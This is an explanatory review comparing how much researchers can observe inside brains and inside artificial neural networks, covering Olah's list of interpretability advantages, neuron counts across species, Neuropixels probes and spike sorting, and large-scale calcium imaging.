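# Large-scale neural recording, connectomics and the observability gap between brains and AI models

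## What can be seen inside a brain and inside an artificial network

In large-scale neural recording, neuroscientists try to measure the activity of many nerve cells at once while keeping their signals separate. In connectomics, they try to map every connection in a piece of nervous tissue, and the finished map is called a connectome. Interpretability is the parallel field for artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators. It explains a network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Interpretability researchers have much easier working conditions, because all of those numbers are stored in a computer's memory and anyone who has the network can copy them. To study single cells in a brain, an experimenter has to pierce it, shine light into it or slice it, and even then most of the cells usually go unmeasured.

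Observability here means how much of a system's internal state, structure and response to intervention researchers can measure. The observability gap is the difference between what they can measure inside a brain and inside an artificial network. Researchers can measure much of a system without understanding it, and the usual example is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and the connections between them, but He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that this map was not enough by itself to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

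### Neurons, units and what joins them

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It gathers input on branching fibres called dendrites and sends output down a longer fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs along the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). The strength of a synapse is how much one spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage.

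AI took the word "neuron" from an early, very simplified account of brain cells. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such cells could carry out simple calculations. A modern artificial neuron, or unit, does slightly more. It multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation.

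Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page from an interpretability group, works through a toy layer of three units. The incoming activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is

0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6 ≈ 0.67.

Another unit has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, and its sum is about −3.02. The function used here, ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activations of the two units are 0.67 and 0. A language model does this kind of arithmetic with far more numbers. He and colleagues put frontier systems at hundreds of billions of parameters, which are the numbers a model learns. Most of them are weights.

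A unit in an artificial network corresponds to a neuron, a weight to a synapse, and an activation, roughly, to a neuron's firing rate. These matches are loose. An activation is a single number, whereas spikes are events in time, so the experimenter has to choose a window in which to count them. Biological neurons are also [more sophisticated computing devices](#) than artificial ones.

*The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises that difference, although it argues that artificial networks should be tractable. A model's weights also normally stay fixed after training, while synapses keep changing with use.

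The largest mismatch in observability is between weights and synapses. A weight is a stored number, positive or negative, that anyone with the model file can read exactly. A synapse stores no such number, so researchers have to infer its strength, for instance from its size in microscope images or from how one cell responds when they make another fire.

Many artificial units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly describes biological neurons as typically encoding several concepts at once. Even a perfect recording of one neuron may therefore leave its role unclear.

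### Olah's list of advantages

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sets out the contrast most directly in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits him as one of the first to attempt a systematic research programme to open the "black box" of neural networks. Olah admits in the essay that he knows little about neuroscience, then lists six reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's.

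Olah writes that neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons, have limited control over which ones, and can present only a limited number of stimuli. He can record every neuron in an artificial network, without noise, as it responds to millions of images, and the neurons are unchanged when he returns to them later.

He next argues that an artificial network's connections come with their weights. Neuroscientists with a connectome, he writes, would still not know whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly. This is somewhat too pessimistic about excitation and inhibition, although strength still has to be inferred. Harvard and Google have released Fish1, a microscope dataset of a seven-day-old zebrafish larva, in which genetic labels mark 26,915 cells as excitatory and 14,510 as inhibitory. Together these are a little over a fifth of the 187,053 cell bodies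 in the volume.

The third advantage is weight-tying, the reuse of the same weights in many places. An image network applies one edge detector at every position in the picture, so a researcher needs to study that detector only once. Olah compares the roughly 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex with roughly 1,000 distinct ones in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. A person can examine 1,000 neurons one at a time. This advantage has weakened more than the others, because nobody can examine a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that way.

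Olah's fourth item is feature visualization. The researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to strengthen a chosen neuron's response. If a whole dog's head emerges, the neuron detects dogs' heads, but if only an eye emerges, it probably detects eyes. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by optimizing images on an artificial stand-in for the biological neuron. Olah doubts that this establishes causes as firmly, because part of the image may excite only the stand-in.

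The fifth advantage is that researchers can intervene on the network by silencing any unit, setting it to a chosen value or editing single weights. In one study that Olah cites, silencing units in an image generator removed trees and windows from its pictures. The last advantage is that everyone can work on the same network. Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron cannot give colleagues access to it, and soon loses access as well. Olah adds that his experiments raise fewer moral worries than work on animals.

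Olah concludes from the second advantage that researchers have "in principle" everything they need to understand a network. But *Trading places*, an article in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, reports that a complete account of a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with 302 units, as many as the worm has neurons, has 2^302 (about 10^91) different subsets of units that one could silence. The article also warns of localization illusions, in which an intervention wrongly ties a function to one part of a network. Free access makes each experiment easy to run, but researchers still have to choose the right experiments and interpret the results.

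In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that systems neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analysis tools find what they are meant to find, and that artificial networks are a suitable place to test those tools.

### Five dimensions of observability

Olah's list includes both kinds of access and methods that use that access. Weight-tying reduces the amount of work, and feature visualization is a technique that full access makes possible. The remaining items give five dimensions for comparing brains with networks.

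Activity refers to what share of a system's neurons or units researchers can measure individually at the same time, and how accurately. Among vertebrates, the larval zebrafish is especially well suited to this because it is transparent. *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity* describes how this lets researchers monitor activity across its brain with a microscope. They use calcium imaging, which films a fluorescent protein that brightens as calcium enters an active cell. The brightening is a slow and indirect sign of spiking. In InceptionV1, by contrast, researchers can read the exact activation of every unit.

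Wiring and connection strengths describe which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. Electron microscopy is the only method that reliably reveals synapses, according to *Studying zebrafish nervous system structure and function in health and disease*. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* used it to trace a network of 208 neurons involved in processing visual motion, after calcium imaging of the same fish had shown what those neurons responded to. In an artificial network, the connections and their strengths are one table of numbers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claim in *Zoom In* that studying this table can reveal meaningful algorithms.

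Perturbation means switching chosen neurons or units on or off, or setting them to a fixed value, and measuring the effect. The main tool in animals is optogenetics, in which researchers genetically engineer neurons to make a light-sensitive protein and then excite or silence them with light. An example from artificial networks is a version of the model Claude that Anthropic briefly released in 2024, in which researchers had turned up the activity pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. A neuroscientist recalls in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) that the model's answers always came back to the bridge, whatever the question.

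An experiment is repeatable if it can be run again on the same system in the same state. A researcher can freeze a language model, reset it and give it the same text a thousand times, whereas a mouse learns, tires and ages between trials. Neuroscientists compensate by repeating experiments across animals. The International Brain Laboratory, for example, has had laboratories around the world test mice on the same kind of task, and it publishes the recordings. This shows whether a finding holds for mice in general, but each test still uses a different brain.

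Brains and artificial networks differ in how easily many people can study the same specimen. Copies of InceptionV1 are identical, so a finding about unit 447 holds for all of them. In biology, connectomics comes closest to this. Everyone who helps correct the Fish1 reconstruction is working on the same fish, but the fish is dead, so nobody can run new experiments on it.

### How many neurons there are to see

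Calculating the share of a brain's neurons that researchers can record requires knowing how many neurons the brain has. That total comes from a near-complete map for small animals, but for mice and humans it is an estimate, and is less settled than textbooks suggest.

| Animal | Neurons | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system of the adult hermaphrodite |
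| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 to 140,000 | Four to seven days after fertilization |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Adult brain |
| Mouse | about 50 million (an older estimate is about 70 million) | Adult brain |
| Human | about 86 billion (disputed range 61 to 99 billion) | Adult brain |

A zebrafish larva is usually said to have 100,000 neurons, but a draft wiring map at Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, contains about 140,000 from a six-day-old fish. The higher count for Fish1 includes the spinal cord and ganglia, and it counts cell bodies, some of which may not be neurons.

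For larger brains, researchers dissolve the tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples and use a stain to identify those of neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015) used this method and found an average of 47.5 million neurons in 19 mice, with individual counts from 38.9 to 63.6 million. These counts exclude the olfactory bulb, which would add almost 3 million. *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* (Valério-Gomes, Guimarães and colleagues, 2018) found 50.5 million in another strain. An older figure of about 70 million still appears in later work, including *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain*, whose totals imply about 72 million. One million recorded neurons would be about 2 percent of the brain's neurons by the newer counts and 1.4 percent by the older figure. The percentage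 depends even more on which part of the brain is being considered, because nearly two thirds of the neurons in the 2015 count are in the cerebellum and only about 10 million are in the cerebral cortex.

The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from four brains, all from men. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculates that, with so small a sample, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five women's brains and counted 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely finds no clear explanation for the difference. Lent (2025) defends the usual estimate in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The dispute matters little here, because a million neurons would be only 0.0010 to 0.0016 percent of a human brain for any total between 61 and 99 billion.

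### The contrast as an objection

The gap is also an argument against neuro-inspired alignment, which tries to make AI systems safe using knowledge of how brains work or data recorded from them. On this view, if researchers who can read every weight still struggle to explain artificial networks, neuroscientists, who see much less, can have little reliable knowledge to offer, and the effort would be better spent on studying the networks themselves. Olah does not go that far. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he calls the link between models and brains "a very deep connection" because he kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. Two facts complicate the argument. First, neuroscientists' access is growing. *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions*, a 2026 conference abstract from Harvard, describes how researchers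 recorded neural activity in a single zebrafish larva and then reconstructed its whole brain. Second, the easy access that Olah describes requires having a network's weights, and most researchers don't have the weights of the most capable AI models.

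## Recording spikes with high-density electrode probes

For most of the history of neuroscience, researchers have recorded single neurons with an electrode, a fine metal contact that measures the voltage in the tissue beside the cells. This method is called extracellular recording because the electrode stays outside the neurons. It times each spike to less than a millisecond, which calcium imaging cannot do reliably, and it works deep in the brain. Its main weakness is short range, because a spike's voltage fades over tens of micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) (Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues, *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, 2026). Lakunina, Socha and colleagues put the limit for isolating a single neuron at about 50 micrometres (*Neuropixels Opto*, 2026). To record many neurons, researchers therefore need many electrodes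 close to them.

### From a spike to a stream of numbers

When a neuron fires a spike, charged atoms flow through its membrane and briefly change the voltage in the fluid around it. Neurons sit so close together that a single electrode picks up signals from several of them, and its voltage trace alone is often not enough to tell which one fired. High-density probes address this with rows of closely spaced contacts, or sites. A spike is largest at the nearest site and smaller at those further away, so each neuron produces its own pattern across several neighbouring sites.

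Neuropixels are the most widely used probes of this kind. Jun, Steinmetz and colleagues (2017) introduced the first version in *Fully Integrated Silicon Probes for High-Density Recording of Neural Activity* and measured how much these patterns overlap. The average site picked up about seven neurons, and the average neuron appeared on nine or ten sites. Four to six sites are enough to tell a neuron from its neighbours.

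The part of Neuropixels 1.0 that enters the brain is a silicon needle, or shank, 10 millimetres long and 70 by 20 micrometres in cross-section, with 960 recording sites. The shank widens into a base that stays outside the brain, where circuits amplify, filter and digitise the signals. The cable carries only digital data, so electrical interference does no harm. This matters because the signals are tiny. The probe's own noise is about 5 millionths of a volt, and Jun and colleagues counted a dip of 50 millionths as a sign of spiking. The probe measures the voltage 30,000 times a second, or about 30 times during a one-millisecond spike.

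Steinmetz, Aydin and colleagues (2021) described a smaller successor in *Neuropixels 2.0*, with the same sampling rate. It has one or four shanks with 1,280 sites on each, so the four-shank version has 5,120. Two probes and their small circuit board weigh about 1.1 grams together, which a mouse can carry while moving freely.

Both versions can read only 384 sites at once. Each site is a patch of titanium nitride 12 micrometres across, and thousands fit on the shanks. Reading a site requires a recording channel, which is a complete signal path with its own amplification, filtering and data transmission, and the electronics for all the channels have to fit on a base small enough for a mouse's head. Researchers therefore use computer-controlled switches to choose which sites to connect, and can reset them in under a second. Steinmetz and colleagues used two probes to sample 6,144 sites in one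 mouse, in eight successive batches of 768.

They also tried connecting two distant sites to each channel, which doubled the stretch of brain they could record at once but halved the size of the spikes. Three such recordings yielded 75, 44 and 20 neurons, compared with 215, 139 and 40 when the team recorded the two sets of sites one after the other. The number of sites on a probe therefore poorly predicts how many neurons it will record.

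### How Kilosort4 assigns spikes to neurons

The probe delivers 384 mixed voltage traces. In spike sorting, software finds the spikes in these traces and groups those that seem to come from the same cell. Each group is called a unit. Kilosort4 is a widely used program for spike sorting (Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024, *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*).

Kilosort4 first cleans the traces. It subtracts the signal common to all channels, which is mostly outside noise, and filters out fluctuations slower than 300 cycles per second. It also corrects for drift, the movement of the brain along the probe, which would otherwise make a neuron seem to move from one site to another.

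The program next compares the recording with a set of generic spike shapes. For Neuropixels 1.0 there are 46,080, one for each combination of 1,536 positions, six waveforms and five spatial sizes. This pass typically misses about half of the spikes because it cannot separate those that are close together in space and time, but it finds enough for the program to learn templates, the spike shapes typical of this recording. The program then goes through the data again with the templates. It finds the one that fits best, subtracts it and searches the remainder, so it can detect a spike hidden under a larger one.

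The last step is clustering. Kilosort4 describes each spike by a short list of numbers that summarise its shape on nearby channels, links it to the most similar spikes and searches for densely linked groups. It deliberately produces too many groups, then merges some of them. One test is whether the spikes of two groups form two distinct humps when plotted along the direction that best separates them. Another uses the refractory period, the millisecond or two after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. If spikes in one group never fall within that interval of spikes in the other, both groups probably come from the same neuron.

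Sorting can merge two neurons into one unit, split one neuron into two units or miss a neuron. Researchers rarely know how often this happens in real data, because checking requires recording the same neuron from inside the cell at the same time. Buccino and colleagues call such datasets "exceptionally scarce". Pachitariu and colleagues instead tested Kilosort4 on simulated recordings, each with 600 neurons whose spike times they knew. They scored each neuron by subtracting the rates of false and missed spikes from 1, and counted it as found if the score was above 0.8. Kilosort4 found 80 to 90 percent of the neurons, and the best program from another group found about half. Kilosort4 also returned some 50 to 100 units that looked sound but matched no simulated neuron well enough. Its developers think these were mostly fragments of simulated neurons.

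Those figures come from the program's own developers and apply to neurons with fairly clear spikes. The simulations contained another 600 sources with weaker spikes, which served as background, so failing to isolate them did not lower the score. In real tissue, spikes from small or distant neurons also tend to blend into the background, which biases recordings towards cells with large spikes.

Recordings are probably also biased towards neurons that fire often, although the size of this bias in real tissue is harder to establish. A neuron that fires rarely forms a small cluster, and Pachitariu and colleagues found that standard clustering methods perform poorly when clusters differ greatly in size. They designed Kilosort4 to handle this, and its accuracy in their simulations depended little on firing rate. Quality checks after sorting can bring the bias back. By default, Buccino and colleagues'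 software does not pass units that go undetected for more than a fifth of the recording, or units with many spikes too small to detect. Both rules remove unreliable units, but they can also remove faint or usually quiet neurons. A neuron that stays silent throughout the recording does not appear in the data at all, whereas a silent unit in an artificial network appears as a zero.

Drift correction has eased one drawback on Olah's list, that neuroscientists soon lose access to a neuron they have found. Steinmetz and colleagues showed mice 112 natural images and used each neuron's responses as a fingerprint to check whether they were still recording the same cell. They estimate that they tracked 93 percent of well-isolated units over gaps of up to 16 days, and 85 percent over three to nine weeks. In one of the three mice, however, they lost almost all the tracked units at once, possibly because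 the probe had shifted sideways.

### Probes of 2025 and 2026

Most newer Neuropixels designs keep the 384-channel limit and extend the probe in other ways. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) presents a version for monkeys with 4,416 sites on a 45-millimetre shank, which can reach deep into a larger brain.

Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor sequences* that the Quad Base has the same four shanks as Neuropixels 2.0 but more channels, so it can read 1,536 sites at once. Its base is 10.2 millimetres wide instead of 3.5 to fit the extra electronics.

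Chang and colleagues used two of these probes to record an average of 1,139 units at a time over 40 sessions in six mice. In 2017, Jun and colleagues recorded 741 neurons at once with two of the original probes, using a quarter as many channels. This suggests that the number of neurons recorded does not rise in proportion to the number of channels, although the comparison is a little unfair to the newer probe because the 741 came from a single example experiment and the two teams selected their units differently. The average of 1,139 is about 0.002 percent of the neurons in a mouse brain.

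| Probe | Shanks | Recording sites | Channels read at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels 1.0 (2017) | One, 10 mm | 960 | 384 |
| Neuropixels 2.0, larger version (2021) | Four, 10 mm | 5,120 | 384 |
| Neuropixels 1.0 NHP, for monkeys (2025) | One, 45 mm | 4,416 | 384 |
| Neuropixels Opto, prototype (2026) | One, 10 mm | 960 | 384 |
| Neuropixels 2.0 Quad Base (2026) | Four, 10 mm | 5,120 | 1,536 |

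More channels also require more computing. Buccino and colleagues estimate that a two-hour recording with six Quad Base probes would take over a week to process on a single machine. Their software spreads the work over many machines and cuts this to about ten hours.

Neuropixels Opto can switch neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, as well as record them. Its shank carries 14 red and 14 blue light emitters, spaced 100 micrometres apart. The light comes from lasers outside the brain and travels down the shank through microscopic channels. Lakunina and colleagues tested the probe in the visual cortex of mice whose neurons made a light-sensitive protein. A single emitter activated neurons over a depth of about 150 micrometres, though the true spread may be larger because the probe records only some of the cells that respond. In another experiment, they used the light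 to excite inhibitory neurons, and nearby neurons, probably excitatory ones, stopped firing.

An experimenter can now use a single probe to disturb a small patch of brain with light and record the result. The light affects every nearby cell that makes the light-sensitive protein, so it cannot single out one neuron the way an interpretability researcher can set one unit to zero. The current probe can also light only one emitter of each colour at a time.

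### A brain-wide map of the mouse

The International Brain Laboratory used Neuropixels probes to survey almost the whole mouse brain during a single task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre. A correct turn earned it water. The pattern was sometimes faint or absent, but for long stretches it was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, so a mouse that noticed this could guess better than chance.

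The laboratories inserted probes 699 times on a grid covering one side of the brain and reached 279 areas. They found activity related to the upcoming movement almost everywhere. Responses to reward were also widespread, but signals about the visual pattern appeared in fewer areas.

The paper's abstract gives the total as 621,733 neurons, but that is the number of units that spike sorting produced, and many of these units mix the spikes of several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, or 12 percent of the units. That is an average of 108 per insertion, compared with 889 units before the checks.

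Even the count of 75,708 neurons is pooled across sessions. Most sessions used two probes, so the experimenters typically recorded about 216 well-isolated neurons at once. If a mouse brain has 50 million neurons, the pooled total is 0.15 percent of them and 216 neurons are about 0.0004 percent. With the older estimate of 70 million, the percentages fall to 0.11 and about 0.0003.

The difference is even larger for questions about how neurons work together. The 75,708 neurons form about 2.9 billion possible pairs. If every session had used two probes with the average yield, researchers would have recorded only about 8 million of those pairs together, or 0.3 percent. For the rest, they cannot check whether one neuron tends to fire just after the other, because the two were never recorded at the same time and usually belonged to different animals.

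Chang and colleagues tested how much information is lost when neurons in a single brain are recorded in separate sessions. They looked for pairs of neurons in which the past activity of one helped to predict the activity of the other, a statistical link called Granger causality. One recording with all eight shanks of two Quad Base probes revealed more of these links than four simulated sessions with two shanks each, although the total number of channels was the same. The separate sessions missed every link between neurons in different sessions, because detecting a link requires recording both neurons at the same time. A link doesn't prove that one neuron drives the other, since both may follow a third.

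*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024), a study of monkeys, shows the same difference on a smaller scale. It reports 1,084 neurons over eight sessions, with 54 to 203 in each. The number per session matters most for a study of single decisions, because each decision happens only once.

Pooled data are good evidence of where in the brain a kind of signal occurs, and the brain-wide map was built for that purpose. Some researchers also hope to use such data to infer activity that the probes missed. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025) takes 20 sessions from the map, each with probes in three to seven of eight selected areas, and tries to infer the activity of the missing areas. The paper tests the method by hiding the data from a recorded area and predicting them. The output for an area without a probe is still a prediction and should not count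 as a recording.

### Single neurons in people

Recordings from people matter most for questions about human values, but they are much scarcer than recordings from animals. Researchers usually depend on patients who need brain surgery or an implant, so electrode placement depends largely on medical need.

*From Neurons to Cognition* (2020) describes the Utah array, an established device, as a ten-by-ten grid of silicon needles that is popular for recording in people and other primates. Such a grid samples at most 100 places, and Pachitariu and colleagues note that its electrodes are too far apart for software to correct drift effectively. An implant's electrode count is also not its neuron count, because one electrode may pick up several cells or none. Even in the Quad Base experiments, 3,072 channels yielded only about 1,139 units.

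Surgeons have begun to use Neuropixels probes during operations. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* (2023) used them to study how neurons at different depths respond to speech sounds. At least two researchers checked the output of the spike-sorting software by hand. The team had planned to use slower electrical signals to locate the layers of the cortex, but technical problems spoiled those signals.

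The method is spreading, but the patient groups are small. Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, write that earlier reports came from only a few centres in the United States. They recorded from six people in the United Kingdom, aged 62.5 on average, who were having a tube fitted to drain fluid from the brain. The research harmed none of them.

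Recording is also difficult in operating rooms. *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* (2026), a study of people with epilepsy, reports that high-density probes isolate more neurons than the fine wires researchers used before. It also reports that movement and electrical interference reduce the number isolated, and that the tissue where seizures begin may contain fewer detectable neurons than healthy tissue. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode in neural recordings* (2026) reports that its sorting software needed adjustment for human data, partly because the human neurons fired less often than those of rodents.

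A less invasive approach is to place a thin, flexible device on the surface of the brain. *Translational Organic Neural Interface Devices at Single Neuron Resolution* (2022) identified 229 single neurons this way without piercing the tissue. A surface device detects nearby cells best, so it does not replace a probe that reaches deeper structures.

If a surgeon could record as many neurons from a patient as Chang and colleagues did from a mouse, that would be about one in every 75 million neurons in the patient's brain. Perturbing chosen cell types with Neuropixels Opto is even further from use in patients, because doctors would first have to genetically modify some of the patient's neurons.

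## Imaging neural activity with light, up to nearly whole brains

Electrode probes record only the neurons close to their shanks. A microscope can film thousands of neurons without touching them, and in a small transparent animal it can film most of the brain. In some animals, imaging is also the only practical way to record many neurons at once. The brain of a zebrafish larva is about a millimetre long. *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, 2026) compares a 20-micrometre-thick electrode in that brain to a 3-millimetre-thick one in a human brain.

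### From a spike to a fluorescence trace

Calcium imaging detects spiking indirectly, through changes in the calcium inside neurons. A resting neuron contains very little free calcium, but when it fires, channels in its membrane open and calcium flows in. Researchers give the neurons a gene for an indicator, usually a version of the protein GCaMP, which absorbs light of one colour and gives off another. The indicator glows more brightly when calcium binds to it, and the glow fades as the cell pumps the calcium out.

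All this takes far longer than the spike. In *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution*, Demas, Manley and colleagues (2021) modelled the response of the indicator GCaMP6s with a rise time of 200 milliseconds and a decay time of 550 milliseconds. Two spikes 20 milliseconds apart therefore produce a single, slightly taller bump. Software can only estimate which spikes caused the bump, a step called deconvolution. In many types of neuron, calcium imaging misses single spikes altogether, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of progress towards simulating whole brains.

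Demas and colleagues' software turns the film into one trace per neuron. It first shifts the frames to undo small movements of the brain. It then identifies patches of pixels that brighten and dim together, and subtracts the background glow of the surrounding tissue. It discards patches that are too small or too large to be a cell body, and merges duplicates of a cell that appears at two neighbouring depths. The usual measure of activity is ΔF/F₀, the change in brightness divided by the resting brightness. A cell that goes from 100 units to 150 has a ΔF/F₀ of 0.5.

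The software keeps only patches with statistically significant brightening, so a neuron that stays quiet throughout the film is missing from the data, much as it is after spike sorting. The two methods can still give different results for the same tissue. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) compares two surveys of mouse visual cortex that used the same images. The survey with Neuropixels probes could link up to 70 percent of neurons in the primary visual area to a particular part of the visual field. The other survey filmed about 60,000 neurons with calcium imaging and found many that did not respond to visual stimuli. Urai and colleagues suspect that the probe survey overestimates the share of responsive neurons, because spike sorting favours cells with large or frequent spikes. Calcium imaging may underestimate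 that share if it misses weak responses.

### How far light travels in tissue

Brain tissue scatters light. For the infrared light that Demas and colleagues used, a photon travels about 200 micrometres on average before it is knocked off course. The share of light that reaches depth d undisturbed is therefore about

e^(−d/200), with d in micrometres.

That is 8 percent at half a millimetre, 0.7 percent at one millimetre and 0.005 percent at two, and a mouse brain is several millimetres deep.

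Two-photon microscopy is the standard way to image neurons in scattering tissue. To glow, the indicator has to absorb two photons at almost the same instant, which happens often enough only at the laser's focus. Any glow that reaches the detector must have come from that point, even if it scattered on the way out. The method is slow because the microscope has to sweep the focus through the tissue point by point.

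A light-sheet microscope is much faster. It sends a thin sheet of light into the brain from the side, and a camera photographs the whole illuminated plane at once. The camera can form a sharp image only if most of the glow leaves the tissue without scattering. The method works in a zebrafish larva, whose brain is translucent and has a volume of about 0.08 cubic millimetres, but not deep in a mouse's brain.

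### A million neurons in mouse cortex

Demas and colleagues sped up two-photon microscopy with light beads microscopy. Their laser fires 4.7 million pulses a second. A set of mirrors splits each pulse into 30 copies, which arrive about 7 billionths of a second apart and focus at depths about 16 micrometres apart. The 30 focal points, or beads, form a column half a millimetre tall. The glow from each bead fades in about the same time as the gap between copies, so the light's arrival time at the detector shows which depth it came from. The microscope can therefore film a whole volume in the time it would otherwise need for a single plane.

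The deeper beads need more light. One of the mirrors releases a fixed fraction T of the light on each round trip and sends the rest round again, so each copy is weaker than the one before it by that fraction. Demas and colleagues chose T to match the light lost in 16 micrometres of tissue:

T = 1 − e^(−16/200) ≈ 0.08.

They sent the strongest copies deepest, which gives a similar signal at every depth.

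They also saved time by measuring as few points as they could. When they removed pixels from detailed films, the software found neurons almost as well until the remaining pixels were more than about 5 micrometres apart. A cell body 10 to 20 micrometres wide then gets only a handful of measured points. The same microscope can film a small volume quickly and in detail, or a large one slowly and coarsely:

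| Volume filmed | Distance between measured points | Volumes per second | Neurons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 mm | 1 µm | 9.6 | Not a count: detailed enough to show parts of cells |
| 2 × 2 × 0.5 mm | 2.8 µm | 6.7 | 70,275 |
| 3 × 5 × 0.5 mm | about 5 µm | 4.7 | 207,030 |
| 5.4 × 6 × 0.5 mm | about 5 µm | 2.2 | 1,065,289 |

The largest recording captured 1,065,289 neurons over nine minutes, in about 16 cubic millimetres of cortex spanning both hemispheres. That is 1.5 to 2.1 percent of the neurons in a mouse brain, depending on the estimate, and roughly a tenth of those in the cerebral cortex. Earlier methods that split a laser beam had captured only about 12,000, according to The Transmitter's *‘Light beads’ method images activity across the mouse brain*.

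This total is less exact than it looks. Between the last two rows of the table, the volume slightly more than doubles but the number of neurons rises fivefold, so the number detected must depend on much besides volume. The software also starts from an expected density of 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, or about 1.5 million in the largest volume, and then rejects candidates that fail its tests. The mice made the indicator only in neurons that release glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, so the total excludes the cortex's inhibitory neurons.

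Filming all these neurons at once can show which of them vary together. In the recording of 207,030 neurons, the team repeatedly brushed a mouse's whiskers and showed it moving stripes. The responses of some neurons more than a millimetre apart rose and fell together from trial to trial. Researchers who filmed one patch of cortex after another could have found the same cells but would have missed this shared variation, just as they miss links between neurons recorded in separate probe sessions.

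The film reaches about 600 micrometres below the surface, so it misses the deepest part of the cortex and everything underneath it. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* describes a different fast two-photon microscope, which detected cells down to about 750 micrometres, in the lowest layer of the visual cortex. But it covered less than one cubic millimetre and found 14,005 neurons.

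### Worm, zebrafish and fly

*C. elegans* is transparent, but imaging its neurons is difficult because they move as its body constantly bends. According to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, the first whole-brain calcium imaging in the worm covered about 100 neurons in an animal that could not move.

Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, imaged neurons across the head in freely crawling worms. Zanichelli and colleagues summarise the data as about 60 animals with roughly 150 head neurons each. The microscope captured 1.7 volumes a second in 16-minute sessions, often split into two halves. The indicator was in the cell nucleus, which makes neighbouring cells easier to separate but blurs timing further. Atanas and colleagues also identified the neurons, so they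 could say what each class of neuron in the wiring diagram encodes. Some neurons encoded different things depending on the animal's state.

Biologists think that only a few of the worm's neurons fire spikes. Most signal through gradual changes in voltage, so a slow indicator probably misses less of the neural activity in a worm than in a mouse.

Light-sheet microscopy was the breakthrough for imaging the zebrafish larva's brain. Böhm and colleagues list *Whole-brain functional imaging at cellular resolution using light-sheet microscopy* (Ahrens and colleagues, 2013) among the studies that established the method. They write that the method can record "almost all neurons in the brain" at once, while Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about 80 percent. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports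 that conventional light-sheet microscopes image the whole brain 0.8 to 3 times a second, so they measure each neuron once every third of a second at best.

Recordings in the adult fruit fly cover less of the brain. In 2021, Urai and colleagues listed the worm, the zebrafish larva and the hydra, a small freshwater animal, as species with whole-brain recordings of single neurons, and added that the fly might follow "perhaps soon". Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest fly recordings in the tens of thousands of neurons. A recording of 20,000 neurons would cover 14 percent of the fly's 140,000.

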